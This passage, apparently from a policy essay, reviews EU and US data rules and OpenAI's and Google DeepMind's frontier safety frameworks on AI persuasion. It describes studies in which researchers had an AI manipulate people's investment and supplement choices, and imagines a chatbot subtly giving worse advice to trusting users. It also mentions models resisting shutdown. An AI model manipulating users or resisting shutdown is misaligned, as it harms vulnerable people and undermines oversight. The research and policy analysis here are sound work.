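The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers commercial advertising too. It bars platforms from choosing advertisements by profiling users with the GDPR's sensitive categories of data, and from using any profiling to choose advertisements for users they know to be minors. These bans again don't cover an adult's loneliness or trust in chatbots, unless the platform infers it from something like a health record. The Act was also written for services that publish their users' content, which clearly include Facebook but less clearly include a chatbot that shows advertisements beside private conversations.

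The EU's Digital Services Act could help outsiders discover who is most persuadable. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. Detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. If a request would expose trade secrets or weaken a platform's security, the platform can ask for changes to it.

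Applicants must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. This rule is sensible for most research, but it means that a researcher who used the data to find out which users are most persuadable would already have promised to make the findings public. The promise covers results, so it probably allows the researcher to publish effect sizes without releasing a scoring program. An ethics board should settle this before the researcher applies, because afterwards the researcher may have to choose between breaking the commitment and releasing something dangerous.

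### American limits on sending data abroad

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but it has two rules against sending Americans' data to rival governments, which might use the data for espionage or influence campaigns.

The first is a Department of Justice rule that took effect in April 2025. It bans the sale of large sets of sensitive personal data to countries of concern, such as China, Russia and Iran, or to people and companies tied to them. It also sets security conditions for some other deals, such as hiring a contractor who would have access to the data. It applies even if the seller removes names or encrypts the data. For health and financial data, "large" means data on more than 10,000 people. For combinations of identifiers, such as a name linked to an advertising ID, it means more than 100,000.

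A persuadability score isn't one of the rule's types of sensitive data. Names linked only to telephone numbers don't count either, because both are ordinary contact details. A foreign government could therefore probably buy a list of names, telephone numbers and scores without breaching the rule. Even if the scores counted as health or financial data, the invented town's list of 5,000 people would be too short for the rule to apply.

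The second rule, a 2024 law, forbids data brokers to pass Americans' sensitive data, including private messages, to countries such as China and Russia or to companies they control. It applies to any amount of data. But it defines a broker as a business that sells data it didn't collect directly from people. It therefore wouldn't cover a chatbot company that sold its own users' conversations, although the Department of Justice rule might still apply.

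Both rules are about foreign adversaries, so neither would stop a fraudster in Ohio from buying a list of persuadable pensioners. Ordinary fraud law still applies to him and to anyone who knowingly sells him the list, as it did to Epsilon.

### OpenAI and persuasion

The leading AI companies also set their own limits, in documents that describe which dangers they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's first version, a trial framework from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion from the list. The company now tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

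OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit these criteria, without specifying which ones it failed. The high bar for severity is a more likely reason than measurability, since researchers have measured persuasion in experiments with tens of thousands of people. Another likely reason is that swindlers and propagandists didn't need AI. OpenAI also argued that many of the risks need society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules against political manipulation, its ban on using its products for campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

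That is a defensible way to sort risks by size, but users lose a defined level of persuasive ability at which the company would have to stop and add safeguards. The blogger thezvi criticised OpenAI in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* for downgrading and excluding key risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought persuasion back in May 2026 under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework sets out three levels of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation, where it describes its approach as "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. Monitoring could well catch a propaganda network with hundreds of linked accounts, but it is less likely to catch a chatbot that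 gives slightly worse advice to a few trusting people, because each conversation looks ordinary.

The new framework's definition of harm includes single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The Epsilon client's fraud, at $23.7 million, was about 2.4% of that sum. Fraud can ruin thousands of persuadable people without coming near the level at which such frameworks apply.

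### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the level of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. A spokesperson told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company was tracking this ability and had developed new tests for it.

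The current wording comes from version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in specified high-stakes settings, and if this can reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The company recommends moderately strong protection against theft for such a model. It argues against costlier security because manipulation causes harm more slowly than other threats and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. That argument is more convincing for propaganda, which people can see and answer, than for private conversations with isolated victims.

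Version 3.1 also added a lower tier for dangers that are significant but not severe. The tier so far covers weapons and misaligned AI but not manipulation, although much of the harm from persuasion would belong there. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the new version an improvement but criticises it for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

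The tests behind the threshold are more developed than anything in OpenAI's documents. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers told the AI to manipulate people's choices about investments or dietary supplements, among other things. It was least effective on health. Success in one area didn't predict success in another, so a single test score can't show that a model is safe.

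An average result can also hide the people most at risk. Suppose a study gives a manipulative chatbot to 500 of its 1,000 participants, and five of them (1%) hand over their savings, while nobody in the other half does. That difference isn't quite statistically significant, but at the same rate, a chatbot with a million users would have 10,000 victims.

### Knowledge of who is susceptible

Neither company's framework sets a limit on knowing who is persuadable. Both cover what a powerful general-purpose model can do, but a scoring model needn't be powerful or general. Neither framework would require a review of the random forest that Carrillo and colleagues trained on a few dozen features, or of a spreadsheet of its predictions.

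Google DeepMind may soon have such knowledge. King writes that the company is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in situations where users might be more susceptible, such as conversations about deeply held beliefs. This research is worthwhile because a test that leaves out susceptible people will underestimate the danger. But its results would include evidence about which situations, and perhaps which people, are easiest to exploit. The framework's security levels protect model weights, not these findings or records about participants.

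Either company could fix this without deciding how dangerous persuasion is in general. It could require a review whenever a team builds something that predicts who will be persuaded, and limit access to it as it already does for unreleased models. The review should also cover models that the advertising department builds to predict who will buy, since a company has the most reason to keep using those.
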